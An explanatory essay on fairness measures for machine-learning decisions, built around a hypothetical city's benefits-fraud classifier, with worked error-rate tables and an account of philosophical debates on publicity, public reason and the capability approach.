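# Public Fairness Measures for Machine Learning: Legibility, Verifiability, Participatory Design and Democratic Oversight

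## What a fairness measure is

A fairness measure is a quantity that people compare between groups, or between individuals, to judge whether a decision system treats them fairly. Examples include the share of each group that a system selects and the share that it wrongly accuses. Computer scientists have proposed more than fifty such measures, according to *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Banks, employers and public agencies use machine learning to help decide whom to lend to, interview or investigate, and they often report a fairness measure as evidence that their decisions are fair. How useful that evidence is to the public depends on whether the people affected can understand the measure and whether anyone outside the institution can check it. It is hard for people to help design a system whose effects they can't understand, or for a democracy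 to oversee an institution whose figures nobody outside it can check.

### From records to decisions

Machine learning means deriving a rule from examples instead of writing it by hand. For example, a hypothetical city pays welfare benefits but has too few investigators to examine every claim. Its records of old claims include facts such as household size and declared income and, for the claims that investigators examined, the outcome (irregular or in order). A learning algorithm searches the records for patterns that connect the facts with the outcome. It produces a model, a formula that turns the facts of a new claim into a score.

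In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the ideal score as a kind of lookup table that lists how often the outcome occurs among people with each combination of recorded facts. A score of 0.7 then means that about 70 in 100 claims with the same recorded facts are irregular. They warn against reading this group frequency as the probability for one particular person.

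A score becomes a decision rule when someone picks a threshold. The chapter's everyday example is the body mass index, a score calculated as weight divided by the square of height. "Above 30, at risk of diabetes" is a decision rule based on that score. The rule is not very accurate, since the index tends to run too high for tall people. Even a crude formula can therefore make errors more often in one group than in another.

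The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If the city considers a needless investigation exactly as bad as a missed irregular claim, the best threshold is 0.5. If it considers a needless investigation three times as bad, the best threshold is 0.75. At that score, an investigation has a one in four chance of being needless and a three in four chance of catching an irregular claim, so the two balance when the needless investigation counts three times as much. Data can't determine this ratio, so officials either choose it deliberately or choose it unknowingly by accepting a default.

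Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), lowering the threshold for one group from 0.50 to 0.30 cut the share of true cases the system missed from 52.6% to 26.6%. It also raised the share of non-cases the system wrongly flagged from 9.3% to 26.9%.

Deleting the column that records each claimant's group seldom prevents discrimination. Many facts that look neutral correlate slightly with group membership, and as *Classification* explains, enough of them together can identify a person's group with high accuracy. A model trained without the column can then use those facts to reach nearly the same decisions. So a city worried about discrimination has to examine the results for each group.

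### One system, several measures

Suppose the city's claimants fall into two groups of 1,000 people each, and the system flags some of their claims for investigation. "Irregular" here means actually irregular, whether or not an investigator finds out.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Irregular claims | 200 | 100 |
| Claims in order | 800 | 900 |
| Flagged claims | 200 | 100 |
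| Flagged and irregular | 120 | 60 |
| Flagged but in order | 80 | 40 |
| Irregular but not flagged | 80 | 40 |
| In order and not flagged | 720 | 860 |

Four common measures come straight out of these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ all claimants | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |
| True positive rate | flagged and irregular ÷ all irregular | 120 ÷ 200 = 60% | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |
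| False positive rate | flagged but in order ÷ all in order | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% | 40 ÷ 900 = 4.4% |
| Precision | flagged and irregular ÷ all flagged | 120 ÷ 200 = 60% | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |

The same 300 flags can be used to defend the system or to criticize it. A city official can truthfully report that the system catches the same share of irregular claims in both groups and that its flags are equally reliable in both. A resident can truthfully reply that it flags claimants in group A twice as often, and that an honest claimant in group A is more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in group B.

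This can happen without anyone rigging the system. The groups differ in their base rate, the share of claims that are truly irregular (20% against 10%). An identity that Chouldechova published in 2017, restated in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, relates base rate, precision and error rates. It implies that if the groups have equal precision and equal true positive rates, the group with the higher base rate must have a higher false positive rate.

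Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, write the measures as conditional probabilities. Let D = 1 stand for a flagged claim, Y = 1 for an irregular one, and G for the claimant's group. The selection rate is P(D = 1 | G), the true positive rate P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G), the false positive rate P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G) and precision P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G). The true positive rate is the share of irregular claims that the system flags. Precision swaps D and Y, giving the share of flagged claims that are irregular. Both are 60% here only because the city flags as many claims as are irregular. If it had flagged 400 claims in group A, 160 of them correctly, the true positive rate would be 80% and precision 40%.

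Group A's false positive rate is 10% because 80 of the 800 people whose claims were in order were flagged. A hasty reader may confuse this with the share of flagged claimants who are innocent, which is 40%, or 80 of the 200 people flagged.

Overall accuracy, the share of all claims that the system classifies correctly, is easier to understand but can carry very little information. It is 84% in group A and 92% in group B, but a system that never flagged anyone would score 80% and 90%.

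The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which sets out how auditors must examine hiring software, gives an example in which the software advances 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979. For software that scores applicants without selecting any, the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants.

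In the benefits example, group A is selected most often, and the ratio for group B is 10% ÷ 20% = 0.5. By a common convention, which Verheyden and colleagues mention, a ratio below 0.8 points to discrimination. Applied mechanically, the convention would identify group B as the victim, although the city investigates group B less. People want to be selected for a job but not for an investigation, so a low ratio here has to be read as an advantage.

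The word "positive" can mislead readers in the same way, and *Classification* names it as a frequent source of confusion. Two texts use it in opposite ways when discussing criminal justice. *The invisible power of fairness. How machine learning shapes democracy* (Beretta, Santangelo and colleagues, 2019) counts a low risk of reoffending as the positive result, so a false positive is a high-risk person whom the system rates as low-risk. In the detention case that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses, a false positive is a person in custody who would not have offended. A published "false positive rate" could refer to either error unless it comes with an explanation of what counts as positive.

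### The measure and the rule

Percentages like the 10% and 4.4% above show unfairness only if somebody adds a requirement, for instance that the two figures be equal. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) borrows two terms from political philosophy to separate what is compared from what is required. The measure is the type of benefit or burden being compared, and the distributive rule is how that benefit or burden ought to be distributed across people. "Equal income" has income as its measure and equality as its rule, while "equal predictive accuracy" has accuracy as its measure and the same rule.

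Machine learning researchers often use "fairness metric" to mean both the thing being distributed and the principle that governs who gets how much. Philosophers use a similar term more narrowly. In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021), the "metric of justice" is only the thing distributed, and the distribution principle is separate. Lundgard argues that people who merge the two can take either for granted, and cannot tell which of them makes a distribution unjust.

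In practice, people usually overlook the rule. Beretta and colleagues list eleven definitions of fairness between groups, and eight of them have "parity" or "equal" in their names. Picking "false positive parity" from such a list looks like one choice, but it selects both a quantity, the false positive rate, and a rule that it be equal across groups. Wilms and Heitz separate the steps more carefully. They start from a metric, such as the selection rate in each group, and compute from it a fairness score, such as the gap between the groups (10 percentage points in the city's case). A fairness criterion then requires the score to take some value, such as zero.

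Equality is only one possible rule. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) sets out four that philosophers discuss, and they lead to different decisions even when everyone agrees on the measure. For example, a vendor might offer the city a replacement system with false positive rates (lower is better) of 9% in group A and 7% in group B, compared with 10% and 4.4% under the present system.

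- Under equality, the levels should be as close as possible. The replacement narrows the gap from 5.6 points to 2, so the city should buy it.
- Under maximin, what counts is the position of the worst-off group. Group A's rate falls from 10% to 9%, so the city should buy it, whatever happens to group B.
- Under priority, everyone counts, but the worse-off count for more. If group A's rate counts double, the present system comes to 24.4 and the replacement to 25, so the city should keep what it has.
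- Under sufficiency, every group must reach an acceptable level. If the city sets the ceiling at 12%, both systems pass and the rule gives no reason to switch.

The city could also easily achieve equality by wrongly flagging 50 more people in group B. This would bring both rates to 10% but help nobody in group A, and the other rules do not support it.

The rule also affects how much an outsider has to know to check a system. Anyone with the two rates can check equality by comparing them, and sufficiency by comparing each with the ceiling. Maximin is much harder to check because, as *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) formulates it, a decision rule passes only if no other possible rule would leave the worst-off group better off. Checking that requires information about systems the city did not build, which the published rates of one system don't provide.

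### Comparisons between individuals

Two other families of measures compare decisions about individuals rather than group averages. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed individual fairness, which compares the treatment of people who are similar with respect to the task. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced counterfactual fairness, which compares the decision about a person with the decision that person would have received if they had belonged to a different demographic group.

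Neither can be calculated from the table of counts. The first requires agreement on what makes two claimants similar, and the second requires a theory of what else in a person's life and records would have been different.

### What a resident could do with the numbers

The group measures also require different information. Anyone who has the list of flagged claims and knows each claimant's group can calculate the selection rates. Precision also requires the results of the 300 investigations. The true and false positive rates require knowing how many of the 1,700 unflagged claims are irregular. The table gives this number as 120 only because the example is made up. A real city would normally not have investigated those claims, so it would have to estimate the number, for instance by investigating a random sample of them, and residents would have to trust the estimate or repeat it.

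Under a criterion that political philosophers set for measures of justice, the information people need to make a claim of injustice must be publicly legible and verifiable. Lundgard's 2020 paper applies this criterion to machine learning and judges that the field's usual measures meet it, since they are single numbers that anyone can look up and compare. The city's residents would have at least five such numbers, some favorable to the system and some not. Which of these numbers could the residents read, check and act on?

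## Why a standard of justice should be public

The city could keep all five numbers secret and still treat its claimants fairly. Anyone who wants the city to publish the numbers has to explain what people lack when an institution treats them fairly but they cannot find out whether it does. The best-known explanation comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls. Machine learning researchers have often borrowed his theory of justice.

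### Rawls's publicity condition

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) imagines people choosing principles for their society's main institutions without knowing their own class, talents or fortune. They must assume that everyone will know the principles as well as if everyone had agreed to them, which Rawls calls the publicity condition.

In what he calls a well-ordered society, everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others accept them. The main institutions also generally satisfy those principles, and people generally know this. So even if the city posted its principles on a website, residents would still need some way of knowing that the benefits office follows them.

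Publicity requires more than general compliance. As Rawls points out, everyone could understand and follow a principle without it being widely known that they do. For example, every caseworker in a city might forgive late paperwork while thinking that the others are strict. If one of them then refused a claimant's late paperwork, the claimant could not appeal to the common practice, because no one would know that it was common.

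Rawls derives the requirement of publicity from the purpose of principles of justice, not from the meaning of the word "justice". People gain from cooperating, but each prefers a larger share of what they produce together, so they need a common point of view from which to settle their claims. A principle that some of them can't know about can't provide one, even if its results are fair.

Rawls also concedes that existing societies are seldom well-ordered, because people dispute what is just. The city's residents may well disagree about whether equal precision matters more than equal false positive rates. Publishing a fairness measure would still let them know which standard the city applies and whether the city meets it. That is useful, though weaker than Rawls's full condition, which includes agreement on principles.

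### Comparing shares in the open

Publicity also influenced Rawls's view of what to compare between people. He chose "primary goods". *Primary goods, social* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, lists these as basic liberties, free movement and choice of occupation, the powers of offices, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. It quotes him as looking for a "practicable public basis of interpersonal comparisons" in features of people's circumstances that are open to view.

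Nobody can accurately measure the obvious alternative, welfare, in the sense of how happy or satisfied people are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that Rawls therefore thought citizens could not sensibly apply a principle for distributing it. Two neighbors can compare their benefit payments by reading each other's letters, but they have no such way to settle which of them is more satisfied. If satisfaction lowered the payment, each would also have a reason to understate it.

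Erin Kelly, a philosopher whose work Lundgard draws on, calls this a "public standard", meaning a standard of measurement that people can apply and interpret consistently across different groups and circumstances. Lundgard compares it to the metric system, which lets scientists in different places understand and compare each other's findings. Defenders of Rawls's measure argue that a measure more sensitive to people's differences would fail as a public standard, because it would need a great deal of personal information and would vary too much with context to allow clear comparisons. Capability theorists, who think Rawls compares the wrong thing, agree that a measure must be public but deny that this rules out a more sensitive one.

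However, a consistent form does not guarantee that the inputs are public. People cannot see the uninvestigated claims behind a false positive rate as they can see a salary or a benefit payment.

### Williams and Cohen on rules nobody can check

In 1998, the philosopher Andrew Williams gave a more exact account of a public rule in a dispute about high pay. Rawls accepts unequal incomes if they benefit the worst-off, for instance by drawing talented people into more productive work. G. A. Cohen, who wanted more equality than Rawls did, objected that talented people could do the same work without the extra pay.

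*Justícia, incentius i constructivisme* (Williams 2009), a later article in Catalan, illustrates the dispute with three incomes. Without incentives, everyone earns 100. With incentives, the incomes are 200, 400 and 800. If the talented worked just as productively for less, the incomes could be 400, 450 and 500. Cohen regards the second distribution as less just than the third, because the worst-off get 200 when they could have had 400.

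Cohen allows exceptions for people who do especially burdensome work, who may earn more, and lets people put their own interests first to a reasonable extent. To judge someone who insists on 800, others have to know how burdensome the work is for that person and how great a sacrifice accepting less would be. Williams replies that others can't verify this. On his analysis, a rule is public if people can know that it applies generally, what its particular requirements are and how far others follow it. A tax law can pass this test, but Cohen's expectation about careers fails it. Williams concludes that Rawls's distributive principles don't govern such choices.

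People can know how far others conform to a standard without knowing what each person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of litter, where people can tell how far others generally refrain from littering without knowing who dropped what. Similarly, a fairness measure could show a resident how often the city wrongly flags honest claimants without revealing anyone's file.

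Williams defends public rules on three grounds. First, people can't freely endorse the constraints they live under if they don't know what those constraints are. Second, citizens who can see each other doing their part share a good that they could not have alone, much as the members of an orchestra need to hear one another to enjoy playing together. Third, people are more likely to support institutions that they can see are just. This third ground rests on a psychological claim, so evidence could count against it.

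Cohen answered in his 2008 book *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, partly with everyday examples. In one, a husband refuses to do the washing-up because of backache. His wife can't tell how bad the pain is, but that is no reason to give up the principle that couples should share housework fairly. In wartime Britain, people expected everyone to "do his bit", though nobody could say exactly how much that was. Cohen thinks a good-faith effort is enough in such cases.

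Defenders of public rules can reply that good faith is enough when it burdens people little compared with what it achieves. When the burden is greater, people without a clear standard may sacrifice more than they owe, and they may reasonably want assurance that others are not taking advantage of them. Andrew Lister goes further in *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives* (2019), arguing that some duties of justice hold only if others reciprocate. According to the encyclopedia, the reply about burdens is incomplete, partly because it doesn't cover cases in which burdens and benefits are about equal.

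Cohen's deeper reply separates principles of justice from "rules of regulation", which a society adopts for their effects. His charge, as Mandle (2009) summarizes it in *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)*, is that Rawls mistakes an all-things-considered judgment about which rules to adopt for an account of what justice is. For Cohen, publicity can be a reason to adopt a rule, but it does not affect whether the rule is just. Williams responds that a principle need not be one or the other. The review of *Rescuing Justice and Equality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains how a principle that holds only under certain factual conditions may still express what free and equal people owe each other under those conditions. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen sides partly with Cohen in *Publicity and Egalitarian Justice*, doubting that Rawls's reasons for publicity support a requirement strict enough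 to exclude Cohen's view.

Cohen is right that something can be unjust even if nobody could ever detect it. An investigator who secretly spares friends treats the other claimants unjustly, even if no record survives. But a benefits office's fairness standard is what Cohen calls a rule of regulation, because officials adopt it for its effects, and publicity matters when choosing such rules. His argument shows that a good result on a public measure doesn't prove justice, but it doesn't weaken the case for having such a measure.

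Good faith is also a poor substitute for a public standard in the city's case. When a husband exaggerates his backache, his wife does some extra washing-up, but she knows him well enough to judge whether he is sincere. A claimant whom the city wrongly flags may go weeks without money, and knows nothing about the people who chose the threshold.

### From societies to automated decisions

Three premises extend the argument to institutions that use automated decisions.

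1. The institution claims authority over people, since it makes decisions that they have to live with.
2. An institution that claims authority over people owes them the means to tell whether it meets the standard that is supposed to justify its decisions.
3. People have those means only if they can read the standard and check whether the institution meets it.

If all three are true, the institution owes people a standard that they can read and check.

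The claim about authority is easiest to defend for a public agency, because a person seeking benefits can't apply to a rival office. It is harder to defend for a bank or an employer, because a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere. Rawls also meant his distributive principles for laws and major institutions, not for the particular decisions of private associations. Applying them to one company's hiring software requires a further argument, for example that many employers buy the same software, so an applicant faces the same model wherever she applies.

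The philosopher Seth Lazar makes an argument that doesn't depend on how Rawls divided up institutions. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), he argues that people who use computational systems to gain new power over others must exercise it legitimately and with proper authority. This requires that reasonably competent members of the political community can determine that they do. The powerful therefore have to explain their decisions and the tools they use to make them.

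Lazar thinks they owe this explanation to the community, not only to the person a decision concerns. For example, the city could truthfully tell a claimant that the system flagged her because her declared income changed twice in a year. That explanation might help her contest the decision, but neither she nor anyone else would learn from it that the system flags group A twice as often as group B.

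In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), Reuben Binns, a researcher on law and computing, points out that automated systems embody standards of evidence and value that the people subject to them may reject. Binns proposes to handle such conflicts with Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that those who exercise political power should justify it with reasons that all reasonable citizens can be expected to accept. A threshold of 0.75, for example, implies that a needless investigation is three times as bad as a missed irregular claim. A claimant does not have to accept "the vendor recommended it" as a reason for that threshold, but a comparison between the harm to honest claimants and the money lost to irregular claims at least appeals to concerns that claimants and taxpayers share.

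Critics of public reason object that people disagree about justice as much as about religion, so allowing only shared reasons may leave very little to argue with. The objection has some force here, since people who accept the same considerations could still weigh them differently and prefer different fairness measures. Public reason can exclude bad justifications for a measure, but it may not select a single measure.

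### A fair system kept secret

Suppose the city's system meets whatever standard the residents would have chosen, but the city publishes nothing about it. Cohen could say that the distribution of investigations is perfectly just. Kogelmann (2021), in *Seeing Justice Done*, considers whether the legal maxim that justice must also be seen to be done applies to the distribution of benefits and burdens.

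But the residents would have the same evidence if the system were unfair. An honest claimant under investigation would have no reason to believe that the city had treated her like everyone else, and if it hadn't, she would have no way to show it. This supports the premise that the institution owes people a way to tell whether its system is fair, even when it is fair.

Secrecy also removes a pressure on officials to keep a system fair over time. John Stuart Mill, writing about voting in 1861, argued that people who have to account for their conduct tend to stick to conduct they can decently defend, even if the public is not well qualified to judge it.

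The city might answer that publication would help people cheat. This kind of defense has a precedent in Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, who held that an act may be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly. Immanuel Kant had taken the opposite view in 1795, arguing that a political act is wrong if the principle behind it could not survive publicity. Taken too literally, Kant's test would condemn some acts that are just. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, police who announced the date of a raid on the local mafia would find nobody there, but that doesn't make the raid unjust.

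A better approach is to be open about the rules for secrecy. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, because even explaining the refusal would reveal what is in it. They can still publicly defend a general rule about when they may do this, with checks on its use. Similarly, the city could publish its model's error rates while keeping secret which facts the model relies on. Knowing that the city wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants in group A doesn't help someone plan a false claim.

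Publication may also reduce privacy. To calculate rates by group, the city has to record or estimate each claimant's group. To estimate a false positive rate, it may have to investigate a random sample of people whom nobody suspects. Even a percentage can expose someone. If a group has only four claimants and the city reports a selection rate of 100%, everyone who knows them learns that all four are under investigation. The city could merge small groups or withhold their figures, but unfairness to those groups would then be harder to see. Privacy is a good reason to limit how finely the city breaks down its figures, but not to withhold them all.

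### A fair lottery nobody can inspect

Now suppose the city drops the model and picks 300 of its 2,000 claimants for investigation by lottery. Everyone can understand the standard, which is that each claimant has a 15% chance. But an official makes the draw in a closed room and then announces the names.

If the official secretly left out 50 friends, everyone else's chance would rise to 300 in 1,950, or 15.4%. Nobody could notice this from their own result. Outsiders with the full list of names could detect some kinds of unfairness from the totals. A fair draw takes about 150 people from each group of 1,000, and would almost never take 200 from one group and 100 from the other. Outsiders could also detect the favor to the 50 friends if they knew who the friends were, since a fair draw would leave out all 50 only about three times in 10,000. But the people who know have good reason to keep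 it secret.

People can understand a standard completely and still be unable to tell whether an institution meets it. A claimant whose name comes up in the lottery has to find documents, answer questions and perhaps wait for her money. She bears this as her part of a common arrangement, so even if the lottery is fair, she has good reason to want assurance that others ran the same risk.

In this case the city could give her that assurance cheaply by drawing numbered balls in front of an audience, without revealing anything from anyone's claim. The cheaper and less intrusive a check is, the harder it is for an institution to justify refusing it.

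### A standard only experts can read

Finally, suppose the city adopts counterfactual fairness and publishes a long technical report that states all its assumptions about how claimants' lives would have differed if they had belonged to another group. Specialists check the report and find that the system passes, but hardly any residents can follow it. This standard does not meet Rawls's conditions. Rawls assumes that each person can understand the principles of justice and use them in deliberation, and he notes that this limits how complex the principles can be.

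The public should be able to understand a fairness standard even if experts check whether it is met. Few people can test their drinking water for lead, and most are content to let a chemist do it. Trusted experts could likewise check the city's system on the public's behalf, so not everyone must be able to do the checking. But people who leave the water test to a chemist still understand what lead in the water means for them. If only experts can read a fairness standard, they end up deciding what counts as fair as well, and training in statistics doesn't determine whether it is worse to miss an irregular claim or to investigate an honest claimant.

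People also need reasons to trust the experts. David Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that even if only a few people are wise, the few who lead politically are not necessarily among them, so one has to look at how leaders were selected. Residents can likewise ask who chose and paid an auditing firm, whether its critics can get the same data, and whether any system has ever failed its audits.

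The third premise therefore needs a small amendment. People must be able to read the standard themselves, but they can leave the checking to others whose independence they can judge. Experiments are needed to find out how many people can read even a simple fairness measure.

Experts may also need some privacy to do their work well. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that central bank advisers with careers to protect were less likely to voice dissent when the bank published the minutes of their meetings. So the city could reasonably let its auditors argue in private, provided it publishes the standard, the result and the reasons for the result.

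### Why distrusted institutions turn to numbers

Institutions often publish numbers for reasons that have little to do with what they owe people. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to quantification when outsiders distrust them. Officials who face powerful critics, unlike those in secure positions, can't simply rely on their own judgment. They need a justification that appears not to depend on them personally, and a figure calculated by fixed rules is easier to defend than an appeal to experience. One of Porter's main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed cost-benefit analysis of its water projects under pressure from rival agencies and other opponents.

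A benefits office that faces accusations of discrimination is in a similar position. A fixed measure helps residents because it limits officials' discretion and gives critics a definite standard to hold them to. But it also gives officials a reason to improve only the number, for instance by wrongly flagging 50 more people in group B to equalize the false positive rates.

Residents who could also see the precision would notice that something was wrong. Precision in group B would fall from 60% to 40%, because 150 flags would now catch the same 60 irregular claims. Publishing several measures makes this kind of manipulation harder, but it also gives residents more to read and lets the city quote whichever figure looks best.

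The city could reduce that last problem by announcing in advance which measure it will judge itself by. The political theorist Jon Elster argues that speakers who adopt an impartial argument in public find it hard to drop when it stops suiting them, because the audience would see them as opportunists. But the evidence on how publicity affects behavior is mixed. Daniel Naurin's 2004 research on industry lobbyists in the European Union suggested that they may appeal to self-interest more in public than in private. The finding may not apply to a benefits office, since lobbyists speak openly for their clients and a benefits office claims to serve everyone. It is still a reason not to assume that publicity will make officials more impartial.

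An announced measure also binds the residents to some extent. If they accept a measure that turns out to ignore something they care about, the city can answer every complaint by pointing out that it has met the agreed standard.

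## When a readable measure misses what matters

Suppose the city wrongly flags two honest claimants. One has savings and finds the investigation merely annoying. The other has none and misses a rent payment while the city withholds her money. She is also blind, and the letter telling her which documents to bring came only on paper. Each counts as one false positive, so the false positive rate would be the same if both had savings and good eyesight.

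Lundgard calls a measure sensitive if it accounts for differences in people's bodies, minds and social circumstances. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether a public measure of justice can also be sensitive.

### Sen's objection to counting resources

The dispute began with a lecture by the economist Amartya Sen, *Equality of What?* (1979). Sen applies several measures to a man with a physical disability who gets half as much satisfaction from any given income as someone who is very easy to please. Utilitarians, who want to maximize total satisfaction, would give the disabled man less income because the other person gets more satisfaction from the same money. People who want everyone to be equally satisfied would give him more. Rawls's difference principle, which favors the arrangement that gives the worst-off the most primary goods, would not adjust his share for his disability.

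Sen then supposes that the man is naturally cheerful, or expects little from life, and so is as satisfied as anyone else. Now even people who want everyone to be equally satisfied have no reason to help him. He has the same income as others and he is content, but he still can't get around. Sen concludes that all these measures leave out "basic capabilities", meaning the ability to do basic things such as move about, eat adequately and take part in community life.

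Rawls had set disability aside because he worried that hard cases might distract people's moral judgment by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen answers that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He also thinks the problem goes well beyond hard cases. In his view, an index of primary goods might be a good guide if people were very similar, but their needs vary with their health, climate, working conditions and even body size.

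The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* explains that the approach that grew out of this lecture differs from accounts of well-being that look only at happiness or only at material means. Supporters of the approach disagree about which capabilities matter. Martha Nussbaum starts from what people are "actually able to do and to be" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *Martha Nussbaum’s Creating Capabilities*, 2011) and proposes a general list of ten, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. Elizabeth Anderson looks for whatever people need to function as equal citizens in a democracy. Sen declines to give a list and leaves the choice to public discussion.

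A defender of resource measures could keep the measure but change the rule to give disabled people more resources. Lundgard reports two replies. The first is that extra money may not get someone past a barrier, such as an employer's refusal to adapt a workplace. The second is that giving it may imply that disabled people are pitiable and that money makes up for what they lack. Anderson adds that redistributing resources alone won't end stigma and segregation, because they don't consist in an unequal distribution of resources.

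### Pogge's demand for a complete ranking

In the 2010 volume that Nine reviews in *Measuring Justice*, Thomas Pogge and Erin Kelly defend primary goods, while Anderson and Richard Arneson defend capabilities.

Kelly (2010), in *Equal opportunity, unequal capability*, thinks the dispute may be exaggerated. Rawls allowed for adjusting people's shares to special needs such as medical problems and learning disabilities, and both sides can accept limits on what society owes people with such needs. Kelly thinks any real differences that remain don't favor the capability approach.

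Pogge argues in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* that neither Sen nor Nussbaum has shown how capabilities could provide a workable public standard. A public criterion of justice has to guide the design of institutions, including how much each person should pay or receive. Sen suggests that people who can't agree on exact weights for different capabilities may still agree on a range, which would settle who is better off in some comparisons and leave others open. Pogge replies that an institution needs a "complete interval ranking", which places everybody and shows how far apart they are. This would require people to agree on a list of capabilities, a way to measure each, their relative weights, and the value of each person's natural endowments as a whole, and Pogge doubts that they could. He asks, for example, whether the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had a severe motor neuron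 disease, was clearly worse endowed overall than most of the laborers and clerks whose taxes would compensate him.

Compensation also raises the question of who must provide it. Pogge imagines a man whose metabolism means he needs 50% more food than each of his five companions, which takes six extra hours of labor a day. Pogge thinks decent companions would help him, but that justice does not entitle him to demand an extra hour of work from each of them. He also objects that compensating people for poor endowments stigmatizes them, and imagines an official letter that begins "Dear Naturally Disfavored". Anderson defends capabilities against this criticism, arguing that a capability measure can meet the demand for a public criterion and that it deals better with discrimination against disabled people than a resource measure does.

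These objections are much weaker when people are judging a single decision system. A city that starts sending its letters in braille only has to find out whether claimants can read them. It doesn't have to rank its residents by natural endowment or label anyone inferior. Pogge also says resource theorists can condemn the exclusion of disabled people from employment or other public facilities as unjust. But to discover that an institution excludes people, someone has to ask what they can do with what it gives them.

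Pogge accepts that capabilities are useful as evidence of flaws in a resource measure. If many people above the international poverty line are malnourished, the measure is flawed. Perhaps the line is too low, or households share food unequally. Officials could assess automated decisions in the same way, comparing groups by a simple number and looking at people's actual experience to find out when that number is misleading.

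In *Two cheers for capabilities*, Arneson (2010) asks which standard best separates better-off from worse-off people. According to Lundgard, Arneson would relax the demand for publicity when it conflicts with improving people's capabilities. Relaxing it is risky because people who can't read or check a measure can't tell whether their capabilities have improved. An institution could easily use this exception as an excuse for secrecy.

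But the publicity requirement may not need to be relaxed much. Each part of a sensitive measure with several parts can still be readable and open to checking. "Nine in ten blind applicants completed the test" is at least as easy to understand as a false positive rate. Several such figures together may not rank every pair of systems, so people lose an automatic verdict about which system is better overall.

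### Are error rates resources?

Lundgard applies the dispute to machine learning by comparing measures on two characteristics. One is whether the measure can be a single number, which people can easily compare. Rawls's difference principle requires this kind of comparison, because applying it means knowing who is worst off. Nussbaum argues that several measures with no common unit would leave that unclear.

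The other characteristic is whether people value the thing measured for its own sake or as a means to something else. A train ticket is a means of getting to work, but it won't get a wheelchair user there if their station has no ramp. Counting tickets misses this difference, so a measure of means tends to be insensitive. Lundgard summarizes the comparison as follows:

| | Can be a single number? | Measures a means? | Sensitive? | Public? |
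|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource measures | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Machine learning measures | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capability measures | No | No | Yes | Yes? |

The question mark stands for Lundgard's view that capability measures can be public in theory but may not be in practice. The "Yes" for machine learning measures also needs some caution, because Lundgard bases it on researchers being able to compare models on shared test data. That doesn't show that a resident can check the system her city uses.

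Error rates only weakly resemble resources. Lundgard defines resources as things people can possess or use, and admits that it is unclear whether accuracy or a false positive rate fits the definition. He relies partly on the fact that researchers often describe a model as "allocating" accuracy to groups. But a false positive rate describes what happens to a whole group, so no individual claimant possesses it or can spend it, save it or give it away. Money paid to one person is also unavailable to anyone else, whereas improving the false positive rate for one group doesn't always worsen it for another.

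A wrongful investigation is a burden in itself, so a false positive rate comes closer than a bank balance to measuring something that matters to people directly. Unlike extra income, which usually benefits the person who has it, a more accurate model may not benefit the people it classifies. Lundgard notes that better facial recognition of a minority group can make it easier for the police to watch that group.

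His central criticism holds even if error rates are not resources. It requires only that a measure can be equal for two groups while the system affects their lives very differently. He claims only a resemblance, and adds that machine learning measures cover far less of a person's life than Rawls's long list of primary goods. If Sen's objection works against that list, it should apply even more strongly to a single error rate.

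### Equal tests and equal accuracy

Lundgard's first case is about online job platforms that search résumés for promising candidates and send them timed tests. Suppose a platform makes sure that disabled candidates get their fair share of these tests, or more. Some of these candidates are blind and use a screen reader, software that turns the contents of a screen into speech or braille. If the test doesn't work with a screen reader, they can't complete it. If it works badly, they lose time navigating the page, even though experienced users can take in plain text faster than sighted people read it. Sending them more of the same tests doesn't fix either problem.

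In 2018, 19% of disabled adults in the United States had a job, compared with 66% of other adults. That gap has many causes. Lundgard describes a plausible way for the measure to fail, but he doesn't report an experiment or show that inaccessible tests caused any particular part of the gap.

The platform could reply that it counted the wrong resource and should have counted accessible tests. But whether a test is accessible depends on who is taking it, so the platform would have to look at the relation between a person and a thing, as Sen recommends. The platform could also detect the problem with an ordinary group statistic. If 80% of sighted candidates passed and 20% of equally qualified screen-reader users did, the difference in pass rates would reveal the problem. So the case counts against measuring opportunity by the number of tests sent, but it doesn't show that every simple number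 would miss the problem.

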